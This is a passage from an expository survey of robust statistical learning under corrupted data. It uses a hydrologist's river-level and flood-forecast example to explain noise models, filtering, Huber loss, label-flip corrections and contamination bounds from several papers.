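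The result changes completely if the method may rely on one particular input distribution. Blanc and colleagues show that for any factor r, however large, there is a class that a fast algorithm learns accurately under malicious noise at some rate ε, but for which no fast algorithm gets even 51% of the forecasts right (guessing gets 50%) under nasty noise at the rate ε/r. The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

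In this construction, every rule has a secret key. Some inputs reveal the bits of an encoded version of the key, each bit many times over. On all other inputs, the labels look random to anyone without the key.

- The malicious adversary can't remove the genuine copies of a bit. It can only add copies that contradict them, and the contradiction tells the learner that this bit is unreliable. The code is designed so that a learner who knows which bits are missing can narrow the key down to a short list. She then tests each candidate on the other inputs.
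- The nasty adversary can replace the genuine copies. The encoded keys consist almost entirely of zeros, so with a small budget it can turn every 1 into a 0. All keys then look the same.

The gap is purely computational, because a learner with unlimited time could try every possible key and reach the errors in the table. It also depends on the learner exploiting contradictions. Many methods instead let an input labelled "flood" cancel the same input labelled "no flood". For such methods, Blanc and colleagues show that an efficient learner that tolerates malicious noise at rate ε yields one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below ε/2. The malicious adversary can imitate each replacement with two additions, one to cancel the genuine example and one to insert the false one. The class with the hidden key is artificial, and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether any natural class behaves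 like it.

### Does it help to hide the data from the adversary?

An oblivious adversary corrupts examples without knowing what else is in the sample, as a faulty logger does, while an adaptive adversary can inspect the sample first, as a saboteur might. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that, when the set of possible examples is finite, any method that withstands an oblivious adversary can be made to withstand the corresponding adaptive one. The learner collects a much larger sample and runs the original method on a random subsample. The adaptive adversary doesn't know which examples will be in the subsample, so it loses most of the advantage of having seen the full sample.

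The proof covers replacements, additions, deletions and label changes. Blanc and colleagues use it for the last step from malicious to nasty noise. But the guarantee requires far more data. If the original method uses n examples, the larger dataset needs about n⁴(ln k)²/γ⁴, where k is the number of options the adversary has for each example and γ is the permitted change in the method's chance of success. For deletions k is 2, since the adversary either keeps an example or removes it. With n = 100 and γ = 0.1, the dataset needs about 500 billion examples, ignoring constants.

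Learning against an adaptive adversary can require more examples than learning against an oblivious one. Consider estimating how many different values a quantity can take when all of them are equally likely. Against an oblivious adversary who deletes examples, roughly the square root of that number is enough, or about 100 examples for 10,000 values. The estimate relies on how often values repeat, as in the birthday problem. An adaptive adversary can delete the few repeats, and Blanc and Valiant show that the estimate then takes roughly 10,000 examples. They also report a later result that, with infinitely many possible values, one task can be solved with finitely many examples against an oblivious adversary who adds data but not against an adaptive one. Hiding the data from the adversary can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed, even where it doesn't change the lowest possible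 error.

### Halfspaces

The gap between what any algorithm can achieve and what a fast one can is especially large for halfspaces, one of the most studied classes of rules. A halfspace gives each of n yes-or-no features a weight and forecasts a flood if the total exceeds a threshold. When every combination of features is equally likely, the best-known older algorithm comes within γ of the lowest possible observed error, but its running time grows roughly like n to the power 1/γ². For 100 features and γ = 0.1, that is about 100¹⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer could carry out.

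In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) give the first algorithm for this setting whose running time is polynomial in both n and 1/γ, and it works even under nasty noise. The algorithm first identifies the few features with the most influence. If these features almost determine the prediction on their own, it fits a rule to them alone. Otherwise, it treats the combined effect of the other features as approximately normal noise, estimates the large weights, and then fits the small ones.

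The tradeoff is a much weaker guarantee, with error at most of the order of ε^(1/25) + γ. At ε = 5%, the first term is 0.89, so the guarantee is worse than a coin toss. Bringing that term down to 0.10 would require a corruption rate of about 10⁻²⁵. The exponent is low partly because the algorithm estimates the large weights from a sample so small that it probably contains no corrupted examples. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say the exponent may be improvable, and the algorithm may well do better in practice than its bound.

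The difficulty comes partly from the yes-or-no features. When the inputs instead follow a normal distribution and only the labels are corrupt, earlier polynomial-time algorithms come within any fixed percentage of the best halfspace's observed error, plus γ. Their proofs use the fact that few normally distributed inputs lie very close to any given threshold, whereas a large share of inputs with yes-or-no features can lie exactly on one.

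## What can be guaranteed in regression, where a single error can be arbitrarily large?

A wrong forecast of "flood" or "no flood" adds at most one unit of loss, so a few corrupt examples can do only limited damage. The loss from a wrong forecast of the river's level has no such limit. If 10,000 readings average 120 cm and one of them changes to 1,000,000 cm, the mean rises to about 220 cm. Regression, which predicts the level from inputs such as rainfall, has the same weakness as the mean, and extreme inputs can distort it too.

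### Wild levels and wild rainfall

Two different things carry Huber's name. Huber contamination is a model of bad data, whereas Huber's loss is a way of scoring predictions. If r is the residual (the actual level minus the predicted one) and γ is a cutoff that the hydrologist chooses, the loss is

ℓ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ γ, and γ|r| − γ²/2 if |r| > γ.

Small errors count as in squared loss, while large ones count only in proportion to their size.

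Suppose the record covers 10,000 days, each with 10 mm of rain, and the river rises 3 cm above its dry-weather level for every millimetre. The hydrologist fits a line through the origin. Under squared loss, each day's pull on the slope equals its residual times its rainfall, and the best slope is the one at which the pulls cancel. A single level reading of 1,000,000 cm then raises the fitted slope from 3 to 13 cm per millimetre. Huber's loss caps the size of the residual in this product at γ. If γ is 5 cm and ordinary scatter is smaller than that, the false reading shifts the forecast by only about 0.0005 cm.

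Now suppose that all the levels are correct but one rainfall entry reads 1,000,000 mm. A day's pull on the line is its residual multiplied by its rainfall, and the loss caps only the residual. The other days together can pull with at most 5 × 10 × 9,999, or about 500,000. The false entry pulls harder than that unless its residual is below 0.5 cm, so the line has to pass within 0.5 cm of it. The slope falls to 0.00003 cm per millimetre, and the forecast after 10 mm of rain is practically zero instead of 30 cm.

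A different cutoff doesn't help, because γ scales both sides equally. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2020) cites classical results showing that one example with both a bad input and a bad label can have an unlimited effect on such convex methods, including those that minimise absolute error.

### Resilience

The two-worlds argument shows that some assumption about the true distribution is necessary. Many results use resilience, which means that deleting any small fraction of the distribution barely changes the quantity of interest. For the mean, suppose that deleting any share of up to 2ε of an admissible distribution, and rescaling the rest, moves its mean by at most ρ. Zhu and colleagues prove that two such distributions have means at most 2ρ apart if their TV distance t is at most 2ε:

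1. The two distributions, P₁ and P₂, share a midpoint R. It is the overlap of their densities, rescaled, and deleting a share t of either distribution produces it.
2. By resilience, the mean of R lies within ρ of the mean of P₁ and within ρ of the mean of P₂.
3. By the triangle inequality, the means of P₁ and P₂ are at most 2ρ apart.

The true distribution and its minimum-distance projection are at most 2ε apart, so the projection estimates the true mean to within 2ρ.

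The size of ρ depends on how far the clean data extend from their mean. Suppose the average of |x|ᵏ, with x measured from the mean, is at most 1. An adversary who can delete a fraction ε of the points moves the mean furthest by deleting points that all lie at the same distance r on one side. The assumption requires εrᵏ ≤ 1, so r is at most ε^(−1/k), and the deletion moves the mean by about εr, which is at most ε^(1−1/k). At ε = 1%, a limit on the variance (k = 2) allows the deleted points to lie 10 units out, which shifts the mean by 0.10. A limit on the fourth moment (k = 4) allows them to lie only 3.2 units out, which shifts it by 0.03.

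| What the hydrologist knows about the clean data (unit scale) | Order of the error | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited variance (k = 2) | ε^(1/2) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Limited fourth moment (k = 4) | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Tails as thin as a normal distribution's | ε·√ln(1/ε) | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Exactly normal | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

These figures ignore constant factors. For river levels with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the values in the 1% column range from 1 cm down to 0.1 cm. If she knows only the variance, corruption must be a hundred times rarer to reduce the error tenfold.

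In d dimensions, the same error bounds hold for the length of the error vector if the moment limit applies in every direction. With finite data, the hydrologist can compare distributions only on simple events, such as "the level exceeds t". Zhu and colleagues show that these comparisons are enough. If no such event differs in probability by more than ε between two distributions, she can delete the top ε of the one with the larger mean and the bottom ε of the other. After the deletions, the first distribution's mean is no larger than the second's. Each deletion moved a mean by at most ρ, so the original means were at most 2ρ apart. About d/ε² examples are enough to match the accuracy of unlimited data.

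### From means to regression

For regression, Zhu and colleagues use the two conditions that replace the triangle inequality for general losses. The true distribution's best model must still do well after any small deletion, and any model that does well after some small deletion must also do well on the whole distribution. A model does well if its excess loss, the amount by which its average squared error exceeds that of the best linear model for the same days, is no more than a set threshold. Neither condition requires the fitted coefficients to be close to the true ones. In the proof for regression, the threshold for the whole distribution is eight times the threshold after deletion, and the larger threshold is the guarantee.

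The conditions are hard to check directly, so the theorem replaces them with limits on fourth moments. Let X be the vector of d inputs and Z the residual of the best linear model under the true distribution. Suppose that

E[(v·X)⁴] ≤ κ⁴·(E[(v·X)²])² for every direction v, and E[Z⁴] ≤ σ⁴.

Minimum-distance projection then has, with high probability, a clean excess loss of order σ²κ²(ε + √(d/n)). When n is well above d/ε², this is of order σ²κ²ε. If the inputs and the river's scatter are normal and the scatter has a standard deviation of 10 cm, κ² is 1.7 and σ² is 173 cm². Ignoring constants, the excess loss at ε = 1% is then about 3 cm², so the forecasts are typically 1.7 cm from the best linear ones. But with ten inputs, d/ε² is 100,000 days, so reaching this loss takes well over 270 years of daily readings.

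### What the fourth-moment conditions rule out

The condition on the inputs prevents the adversary from erasing one of them. Suppose a gauge in a side valley records rain on only 1% of days, always 20 mm. With ε = 1%, the adversary can replace all of those days with dry ones. The record then doesn't show how the river responds to rain in that valley. If the response could be either 0 or 1,000 cm, any forecast is off by at least 500 cm on 1% of days in one of the two cases. That gives an excess loss of 2,500 cm², and the loss can be arbitrarily large because the response has no limit.

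Zhu and colleagues call this "dimension deletion". It can happen even if the rainfall is never extreme and determines the levels exactly. The value of κ shows how exposed an input is. If an input is nonzero on a share q of days, κ⁴ is at least 1/q, or 100 for the valley gauge. With unlimited data, the theorem applies only if ε is below 1/(8κ⁴), so it covers only adversaries who corrupt fewer than an eighth as many days as the input is nonzero. For normally distributed inputs, the limit on ε is about 4%. A known cap on the size of the coefficients can replace the condition if the inputs vary by some minimum amount in every direction.

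The condition on the residuals limits the excess loss that a few unusual days can cause. Suppose a single input, scaled so that its average square is 1, equals 3.16 on 1% of days. On those days, the level is D units above normal in world 1 and D units below normal in world 2. On all other days, it is normal in both worlds. An adversary with ε = 1% can make world 2 look like world 1. The best slopes in the two worlds are 0.032D and −0.032D, so every estimate has an excess loss of at least 0.001D² in at least one of them. Without a limit on the residuals, D can be arbitrarily large. If their fourth moment is at most 1, D can be about 3.16, which gives a lower bound of 0.01, equal to ε.

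The same construction shows that no method can improve on order ε under these assumptions. The construction works because the unusual levels coincide with the unusual inputs. If the river's scatter is independent of the rainfall, Zhu and colleagues reduce the order from ε to ε^(3/2), or 0.001 at ε = 1%. If inputs and scatter also have tails as thin as a normal distribution's, the order improves further to ε², up to logarithmic factors.

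### Filtering

Projection is impractical to compute because it searches over a vast set of distributions. The fast methods instead use the fact that corrupted points that shift the mean also increase the variance. If a share ε of the points moves the mean by Δ in some direction, those points must lie about Δ/ε from the true mean on average, so they add at least about Δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. At ε = 1%, moving the mean by 0.5 adds 25 to a variance that should be 1. If the variance looks ordinary in every direction, the mean can't be off by much more than √ε.

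Checking each point's distance from the centre is not enough to find corrupted points. With 10,000 measurements per example, each of unit variance, an ordinary point lies about 100 units from the centre. An adversary can place 1% of the points 100 units out, all in the same direction. None of them stands out by its distance, but together they move the mean by one standard deviation. They also raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 100, so a method that looks for the direction with the largest variance will find them.

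Filtering turns this into an algorithm:

1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance there is no larger than clean data could produce, stop and use the points that remain.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Remove points at random, each with a probability proportional to its score, and start again.

When the variance is far too large, the outliers account for most of the total score. Each round therefore removes more outliers than good points on average, so the algorithm removes all the outliers before it has removed many good points.

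Pensia and colleagues repair Huber's loss by first filtering the inputs alone, which removes the rainfall entry of 1,000,000 mm. They then fit a line to the remaining days with Huber's loss, which limits the effect of the wild levels. If the k-th moments of the inputs are limited (for k of at least 4) and the scatter is independent of the inputs, the error in the coefficients is of order σε^(1−1/k), where σ is now the standard deviation of the scatter. For normally distributed inputs, the error is of order σε·√ln(1/ε), which is close to the optimum, and the number of examples needs to grow only in proportion to the number of inputs. The method assumes that the hydrologist knows how the clean inputs vary and correlate. If she knows only that their variance in every direction is between 1/2 and 2, the error bound weakens to order σ√ε.

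### Sever

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the filter to gradients, so it works with many kinds of model. An example's gradient shows the direction and strength of its pull on the model's parameters. Outliers that distort the model must have large gradients that point in a similar direction. Sever trains the model as usual, computes every example's gradient, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then removes the examples whose gradients are farthest from the average along that direction and trains again. An older method estimates the average gradient robustly at every training step, which takes more computation.

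Sever is guaranteed to stop at a point where the true average gradient is at most of order σ√ε, where σ now measures how much the clean gradients vary. This bound does not grow with the number of parameters. If the risk also curves upwards with curvature at least ξ, the clean excess loss is of order σ²ε/ξ. A neural network's risk can have many flat points, so a small gradient alone doesn't imply a low loss.

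The experiments tested two tasks, with a clean test set in each.

| Task | Outliers added | Without outliers | Sever | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter, share of emails misclassified | 1% | 3% | 7.34% | 13.43–20.48% |
| Drug activity, mean squared error | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51–2.33 |

The other defences removed points that were far from the mean or had a large loss or gradient. In the regression tests, most of these defences did worse than removing nothing, because they removed mainly good data, which increased the proportion of outliers.

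With 3% outliers, Sever's error on spam classification rose to 13.53% under the worst attack. The model at first classified some outliers correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever did not detect them. They began to do damage only after Sever had removed the others. With three rounds of removal instead of two, the error under the six troublesome attacks fell to at most 7.4%.

These results are better than the theory guarantees. For linear regression, the theorem requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples. With the drug data's 410 inputs and ε = 10%, that is about 10¹⁵ examples, but the training set had 3,084. The researchers also made Sever's task easier by giving it the share of outliers, which it used to set the number of points to remove, and by tuning the models on uncorrupted data.

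### Sum-of-squares methods

Filtering checks variances, which a computer can do quickly in all directions at once. To use a limit on fourth moments, an algorithm would have to check that no direction has too large a fourth moment, and no fast way to do this is known in general. Sum-of-squares methods instead look for a large subset of the data for which the allowed fourth moment minus the actual one can be written as a sum of squares of polynomials in the direction v. A sum of squares is never negative, so writing the difference this way certifies that the limit holds in every direction. A computer can search for such a certificate by semidefinite programming, a well-understood kind of convex optimisation.

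In exchange, the clean data must meet the slightly stronger condition that such a certificate exists. Zhu and colleagues report that an early method of this kind reached an excess loss of order √ε under their fourth-moment conditions, and that a later one, by Bakshi and Prasad, reached ε but needs a number of examples that grows roughly with d², while projection needs only about d. The programs are also very large, and Pensia and colleagues say that one such method runs in polynomial time but is not very practical.

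### What fast algorithms give up

*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) examines how much accuracy a fast algorithm has to sacrifice by comparing the known methods for normally distributed inputs under strong contamination. An important quantity is the condition number c, the ratio of the inputs' largest variance in any direction to their smallest. For readings from two rain gauges with equal variances and a correlation of 0.98, c is 99, because the sum of the readings has 99 times the variance of their difference.

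| Method | Examples needed | Running time | Typical prediction error | With ε = 1%, σ = 10 cm, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d/ε² | exponential | σε | 0.1 cm |
| Best polynomial-time methods | d²/ε² | polynomial | σε·ln(1/ε) | 0.5 cm |
| Earlier fast methods, if εc² is small | d/ε | close to linear | σc√ε | 4 cm |
| Method of Adil and colleagues, if εc is small | d/ε⁴ | close to linear | σ√(εc) | 2 cm |

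The prediction error is the square root of the excess loss, σ is the standard deviation of the scatter, and the table ignores constants and most logarithms. The slower polynomial-time methods can avoid dependence on c by first estimating how the inputs vary and correlate, then rescaling them so that c is close to 1. They need about d² examples because of that estimation step.

The last row comes from a better analysis of an existing algorithm, which alternates between fitting and filtering. Earlier proofs for it needed about d² examples, while Adil and colleagues need a number proportional to d. However, their number grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² in the second row. At ε = 1%, their method therefore needs fewer examples than those in the second row only when there are more than about 10,000 inputs.

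They also give evidence that the remaining gap is real. A statistical query algorithm uses the data only through averages of limited precision, as most practical methods do. Any efficient algorithm of this type needs about d² examples to improve on σ√(εc). But the bound includes a factor that shrinks exponentially in 1/ε, so at ε = 1% it rules out nothing for any realistic number of inputs.

A second result shows that, for inputs with large εc, algorithms based on low-degree polynomials need at least about dε²c² or d²ε² examples, whichever is fewer, to do much better than a model that always predicts zero. Neither result rules out a fast algorithm of an entirely different kind.

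### When only the readings are corrupt

If the hydrologist can trust her rainfall figures, she can use Huber's loss or the absolute loss without a filter. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where each day's level reading is corrupt with probability ε regardless of the rainfall, though the false value may depend on the rainfall. For normally distributed inputs, minimising the average absolute error gives coefficients with an error of order σ(√(d/n) + ε), and linear programming can do this quickly.

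An earlier paper had claimed that no method could improve on the σε in this formula. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the proof was wrong and that the error can shrink to zero as the record grows, even at a constant corruption rate. They use the days with the most rain. For any given amount of rain, false readings can shift the median level afterwards by about σε. A 1 cm shift changes the estimated slope by 0.1 cm per millimetre after 10 mm of rain, but by only 0.01 after 100 mm. As the record grows, the hydrologist can limit the estimate to wetter and wetter days and still have enough of them.

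The improvement is slow, because very wet days are rare when rainfall has normal tails. With one input, the σε term shrinks by a factor of √ln(nε²). At ε = 10%, going from 10,000 days to 100 million reduces it by a factor of only 1.7. With many inputs, the method has to examine the extreme days separately in every direction, which is infeasible. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that for a statistical query algorithm making a reasonable number of queries, the number of examples needed to reach an error m times smaller than σε grows like d to a power of order m². So in practice, σε remains the limit when there are many inputs.

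The improvement also requires that the adversary cannot choose which days to corrupt. If it can inspect the record and use its whole budget on the wettest days, then again no method can guarantee an error below σε, however much computation it uses.

The other extreme is errors that are unrelated to the rainfall, such as surges from a faulty power supply that add random amounts to some readings. The hydrologist can then recover the true coefficients even if most readings are corrupt, whereas an adversary who controls more than half of them can prevent any useful guarantee. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) studies this case when the correct readings fit the linear model exactly. The best efficient algorithms known need about d/α² examples, where d is the number of inputs and α is the share of correct readings. With ten inputs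 and 90% of the readings corrupt, that is about 1,000 days of readings.

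## What if the distortion touches every example or follows a pattern?

The minimum errors for classification and regression apply when an adversary puts the corruption where it does the most harm. Many real distortions follow a more regular pattern. They may affect every reading equally, as in case B, or depend on the river's level, as in case C, where the gauge drops readings more often during floods. The pattern can matter more than the share of data affected. Random errors in 30% of the labels can leave the best model unchanged, while outliers in 5% of the readings can cause a minimum error that no amount of data removes.

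### Label flips at a known rate

Suppose an observer writes "flood" or "no flood" each day and picks the wrong word with probability ρ, whatever the weather. This is Angluin and Laird's random label noise, which turns a clean 0–1 loss of L into an observed loss of (1−2ρ)L + ρ. The models keep the same ranking, but the differences between their losses are multiplied by 1−2ρ. Dividing the observed excess loss by 1−2ρ gives the clean one. At ρ = 0.3, an observed excess loss of 0.02 means a clean one of 0.05.

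Sampling errors grow by the same factor, so she needs about six times as many examples (2.5²) for the same accuracy. At ρ = 0.45 she needs a hundred times as many. But the excess loss still goes to zero with enough data.

For other losses, she can correct the loss itself. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, build on a method that Natarajan and colleagues introduced in 2013. If the labels are +1 and −1 and a is the forecast, the corrected loss is

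ℓ̃(y, a) = [(1−ρ)·ℓ(y, a) − ρ·ℓ(−y, a)] / (1−2ρ).

At ρ = 0.3, a forecast that matches the recorded label scores −0.75 under the corrected 0–1 loss, and one that contradicts it scores 1.75. A forecast that matches the true label also matches the recorded label 70% of the time, so it averages 0.7 × (−0.75) + 0.3 × 1.75 = 0. A forecast that contradicts the true label averages 0.7 × 1.75 + 0.3 × (−0.75) = 1. The corrected loss therefore has the same average on the noisy labels as the ordinary loss has on the true ones.

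### Other invertible distortions

The same correction works for any known, invertible distortion of the labels. Let T be the table of probabilities with which each true label turns into each recorded one. If another table R undoes T, R turns any loss into a corrected loss whose average under P̃ equals the original loss's average under P. R may contain negative numbers, as in the example above, so it need not describe a real process that changes labels. Van Rooyen and Williamson apply the method to labels that are sometimes missing and to "partial" labels, which list several candidates including the right one. They prove that the excess loss still shrinks like 1/√n in these cases. The distortion affects only the constant in front, which grows with the largest value of the corrected loss.

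The correction matters most when the flips are uneven. Suppose the observer misses 30% of floods but never invents one, and the river floods on 60% of days with 30 mm of rain. The record shows floods on only 42% of those days, so ERM on the raw labels forecasts "no flood" and is wrong 60% of the time. Forecasting "flood" would be wrong only 40% of the time. Under the corrected loss, the two forecasts score 0.60 and 0.40, their true error rates.

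All this requires knowing the distortion. If the true flip rate is 30% in both directions but the hydrologist assumes 20%, a model with a clean error of 10% has an observed error of 34%, and she calculates a clean error of (0.34 − 0.20)/0.60 = 23%. That is too high, but she still picks the right model because the models' ranking doesn't change. With uneven flips, a wrong estimate can change her choice. If she thinks the observer misses 10% of floods, she puts the chance of a flood after 30 mm at 0.42/0.9 = 47% and makes the wrong forecast. If she assumes 20%, she gets 52.5% and makes the right one, even though 20% is also wrong.

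Van Rooyen and Williamson show that such a mistake changes the corrected loss of any example by at most the distance between the two inverse tables, multiplied by the largest uncorrected loss. For symmetric flips and 0–1 loss, this bound is 0.33 if she mistakes a rate of 25% for 20%, but 5 if she mistakes 45% for 40%. The closer the labels are to coin tosses, the more precisely she has to know the flip rate. She can sometimes estimate it from the record. If the river always floods after 80 mm of rain, the share of those days labeled "no flood" is the rate at which the observer misses floods.

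### How random flips defeat boosting

Random flips do not change which model has the lowest 0–1 loss, but few algorithms minimise that loss directly. Boosting combines many weak rules into a weighted vote, and the best-known versions choose the weights by minimising a convex loss, one whose curve never bends downwards. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) restates a theorem the pair proved in 2010. For any flip rate between 0 and 1/2 and any loss in a broad convex family, there is a problem with only three different inputs on which some weighted vote is perfect, but the vote that minimises the loss on the noisy labels is wrong half the time. Without noise, driving the same loss to zero would give a perfect vote.

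*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) describes a test problem that helps explain the failure. In a river version of it, there are 21 warning signs, and their majority vote is always right. All 21 signs are right on a quarter of days, and only 11 are right on the others. Suppose every sign has weight 1, and z is the number of votes for the recorded label minus the number against it. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)), is about 21 when the observer mislabels a day on which all signs agree, but only 1.3 when the vote is close. An algorithm can therefore lower its average loss by changing the weights to make the clear votes less lopsided, even if many of the close votes then come out wrong. The paper attributes the failure of one such method, LogitBoost, to the large influence of mislabelled clear cases.

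If the hydrologist knows the flip rate, she can correct the logistic loss with the formula above. The correction subtracts the linear term ρz/(1−2ρ), so the loss stays convex. Van Rooyen and Williamson show that a large family of losses can stay convex after correction. The exponential loss e^(−z), which AdaBoost uses, does not.

Another option is a loss that needs no correction. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, has the same minimiser with and without random flips if the weights have a fixed maximum length. But Long and Servedio show that this minimiser can be useless even on clean data. In one version of their example, all labels are +1, and the inputs are (1, 0) and (0.05, 0.999) on a quarter of days each and (0.05, −0.1) on the other half. A rule that uses only the first number gets every day right. Minimising the unhinged loss gives weights proportional to the average input, (0.29, 0.20),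 which give the third input a negative score, so the model is wrong on half of days, with or without noise. This happens because increasing the margin lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is already right on that day or wrong. They add that the unhinged loss has worked reasonably well on natural data.

### Flip rates that depend on the weather

An observer may make more mistakes in heavy rain than on dry days. Massart noise models this by letting the flip rate ρ(x) vary with the input x in any unknown way, as long as it never exceeds some ρ_max below 1/2. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026) describe Massart noise as a realistic model between purely random and adversarial flips in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*.

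Suppose the weather determines whether the river floods, and let c be the true rule. A model f makes the same observed errors as c wherever they agree. Where they disagree, f contradicts the recorded label with probability 1−ρ(x) and c contradicts it with probability ρ(x). Every such day therefore adds 1−2ρ(x), which is at least 1−2ρ_max, to the gap between their observed losses. It follows that

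clean error of f ≤ (observed loss of f − observed loss of c)/(1−2ρ_max).

Under Massart noise, most labels on every input are right, so if the class contains c, ERM with unlimited data has no gap and therefore no clean error. Under agnostic noise with the same total share of wrong labels, say 5%, no fixed rule could guarantee clean error below 10%, because an adversary can mislabel half of the 20 mm days and make the record useless there.

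If the class doesn't contain the true rule, uneven flips can change how the models rank by loss. Suppose model A is wrong on 10% of days, all with a flip rate of 0.4, and model B is wrong on 4% of days, all when the observer never errs. A's observed loss is 0.2 × 10% = 2 percentage points above that of the true rule, and B's is 4 points above it. ERM therefore chooses A, even though A has the higher clean error. The inequality limits ERM's clean error to 1/(1−2ρ_max) times the lowest in the class, or five times when ρ_max = 0.4.

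### Small shifts of every reading

In case B the offset can't be found from the readings alone, but a bound on its size still limits the error. Chao and Dobriban calculate the lowest mean squared error that any method can guarantee when estimating an average level against three increasingly strong adversaries. They measure the shift in W2, which is like W1 but uses the root mean square of the distances, so moving a few readings a long way counts for more. For a constant offset of 2 cm, both distances are 2 cm.

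| How the adversary shifts the readings | Lowest guaranteed squared error | 100 readings | 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by the same amount | ε² + σ²/n | 5.00 cm² | 4.01 cm² |
| Each independently, by the same random rule | ε² + σ²/(n−1), unless ε is tiny | 5.01 cm² | 4.01 cm² |
| In coordination, after seeing the whole sample | (ε + σ/√n)² | 9.00 cm² | 4.41 cm² |

The numbers are for ε = 2 cm and a standard deviation σ of 10 cm. The strongest adversary does more damage in small samples because it can push the whole record further in the direction its average is already off.

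In all three cases, the ordinary average achieves exactly the lowest possible error, whatever the size of ε. Against outliers, the average was the worst choice and the median was the best. A hydrologist who doesn't know which problem she has loses little by using the median. With a constant offset and 100 normally distributed readings, the median's squared error is about 5.6 cm², compared with 5.0 cm² for the average.

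Regression gives a similar result if she can trust the rainfall figures and only the levels shift. Chao and Dobriban show that ordinary least squares has the lowest guaranteed prediction error, (ε + σ√(p/n))² for p coefficients. With 10 coefficients and 1,000 days, that is again 9 cm². The coefficients can be much further off. Suppose the readings of two neighbouring rain gauges typically differ by only 0.14 mm. A 2 cm shift in the levels can then change each of their coefficients by about 14 cm per millimetre, in opposite directions, while hardly any forecast changes by more than a few centimetres.

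### When the inputs shift too

Zhu and colleagues allow the inputs to shift as well and measure the total movement in W1. For outliers, they relied on resilience to deletions, but deletion has no direct equivalent when every point may move. They therefore treat deletion as a kind of movement, since deleting part of a distribution changes its mean in the same way as moving that part to the new mean. Their W1 version of resilience considers only "friendly" movements, which cover an average distance of at most ε and bring each point's value of a chosen quantity closer to that quantity's new mean. For any two distributions within ε of each other, friendly movements can turn both into the same intermediate distribution. If such movements barely change the quantity's mean, it must be nearly the same in the two original distributions.

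For regression, they assume that the third moments of the inputs and residuals are at most σ₁³ in every direction, that the best model's mean squared error is at most σ₂², and that the coefficient vector has a length of at most R. With unlimited data, minimum-distance projection then has a clean squared loss of at most

σ₂² + O(σ₁^(3/2)·R^(5/2)·√ε + R⁴ε²),

where R counts as 1 if it is smaller. The limit on the coefficients is necessary because a large coefficient turns a small error in the input into a large error in the forecast.

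Suppose the hydrologist predicts the river's level from the level upstream, with R = 1, σ₁ = 10 cm and ε = 2 cm. Ignoring constants, the distortion adds about 45 + 4 = 49 cm² to the loss, far more than the 4 cm² that a constant 2 cm offset adds, because W1 limits only the average movement. The adversary could move 9% of the readings by 22 cm each and leave the rest alone. The average movement would still be about 2 cm, but this can hide a squared error of 0.09 × 22², or about 45 cm². If she knows that every reading has the same offset, she can get a much better guarantee.

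### Readings that go missing

In case C, the gauge loses some readings but records the rest correctly. If it loses readings with the same probability at every level, the hydrologist has less data, and statisticians call the lost readings "missing completely at random". If the probability can depend on the level in any way, the record may be worthless, since the gauge could have lost every reading above a certain height.

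*Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model between these extremes called realizable contamination. In its simplest form, the gauge records each level with a probability between 1−ε and 1, and the hydrologist doesn't know how this probability varies. Here ε limits the probability of losing a reading at any one level, while the total share of lost readings can be much smaller. In case C, the gauge loses half the flood readings and no others, so ε is 0.5 even though only 5% of all readings are missing. The paper's real example is an income survey whose response rate ranged from about 60% to 85% and was lowest among people with very low or very high incomes. Administrative records supplied the incomes of those who did not respond.

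Without assumptions about the river, the flood frequency in case C was uncertain by at least 2.4 percentage points. But if the true levels follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, the hydrologist can estimate their mean as accurately as she likes, given enough data. This works for any ε below 1, even if the gauge loses most of the readings. Under Huber contamination, more data can't reduce the error below a certain minimum, and no estimate has any guarantee once ε reaches 0.5.

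The information lies in the tails. Measure levels in standard deviations, and suppose the mean is either 0 or δ. The ratio of the two normal densities at level x is exp(δx − δ²/2). As long as this ratio stays between 1−ε and 1/(1−ε), the gauge can hide the difference by dropping some readings in one world and others in the other. But the ratio grows without limit as x increases, and at about x = ln(1/(1−ε))/δ the gauge can no longer compensate for it. Readings that far out are very rare. To observe enough of them, the hydrologist needs a number of readings of the order

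exp((ln(1/(1−ε))/δ)²),

in addition to the usual 1/(δ²(1−ε)) for sampling error. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that this matches the best possible sample size, up to constants. The next table shows both terms for ε = 0.1 and a river with a standard deviation of 10 cm.

| Desired accuracy | δ | Readings for sampling error | Readings for the tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 0.05 | 440 | 85 |
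| 0.3 cm | 0.03 | 1,200 | 230,000 |
| 0.2 cm | 0.02 | 2,800 | 10¹² |
| 0.1 cm | 0.01 | 11,000 | 10⁴⁸ |

The last column ignores constants in the exponent. A factor of one half would turn 10⁴⁸ into 10²⁴, which is still far more readings than any record contains. The estimate does converge to the truth, but the hydrologist can make practically no progress below a certain error. At ε = 0.1, that error is between 0.5 and 0.2 cm. At ε = 0.9, even an accuracy of 5 cm takes about a billion readings.

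### Estimating the mean from the extremes

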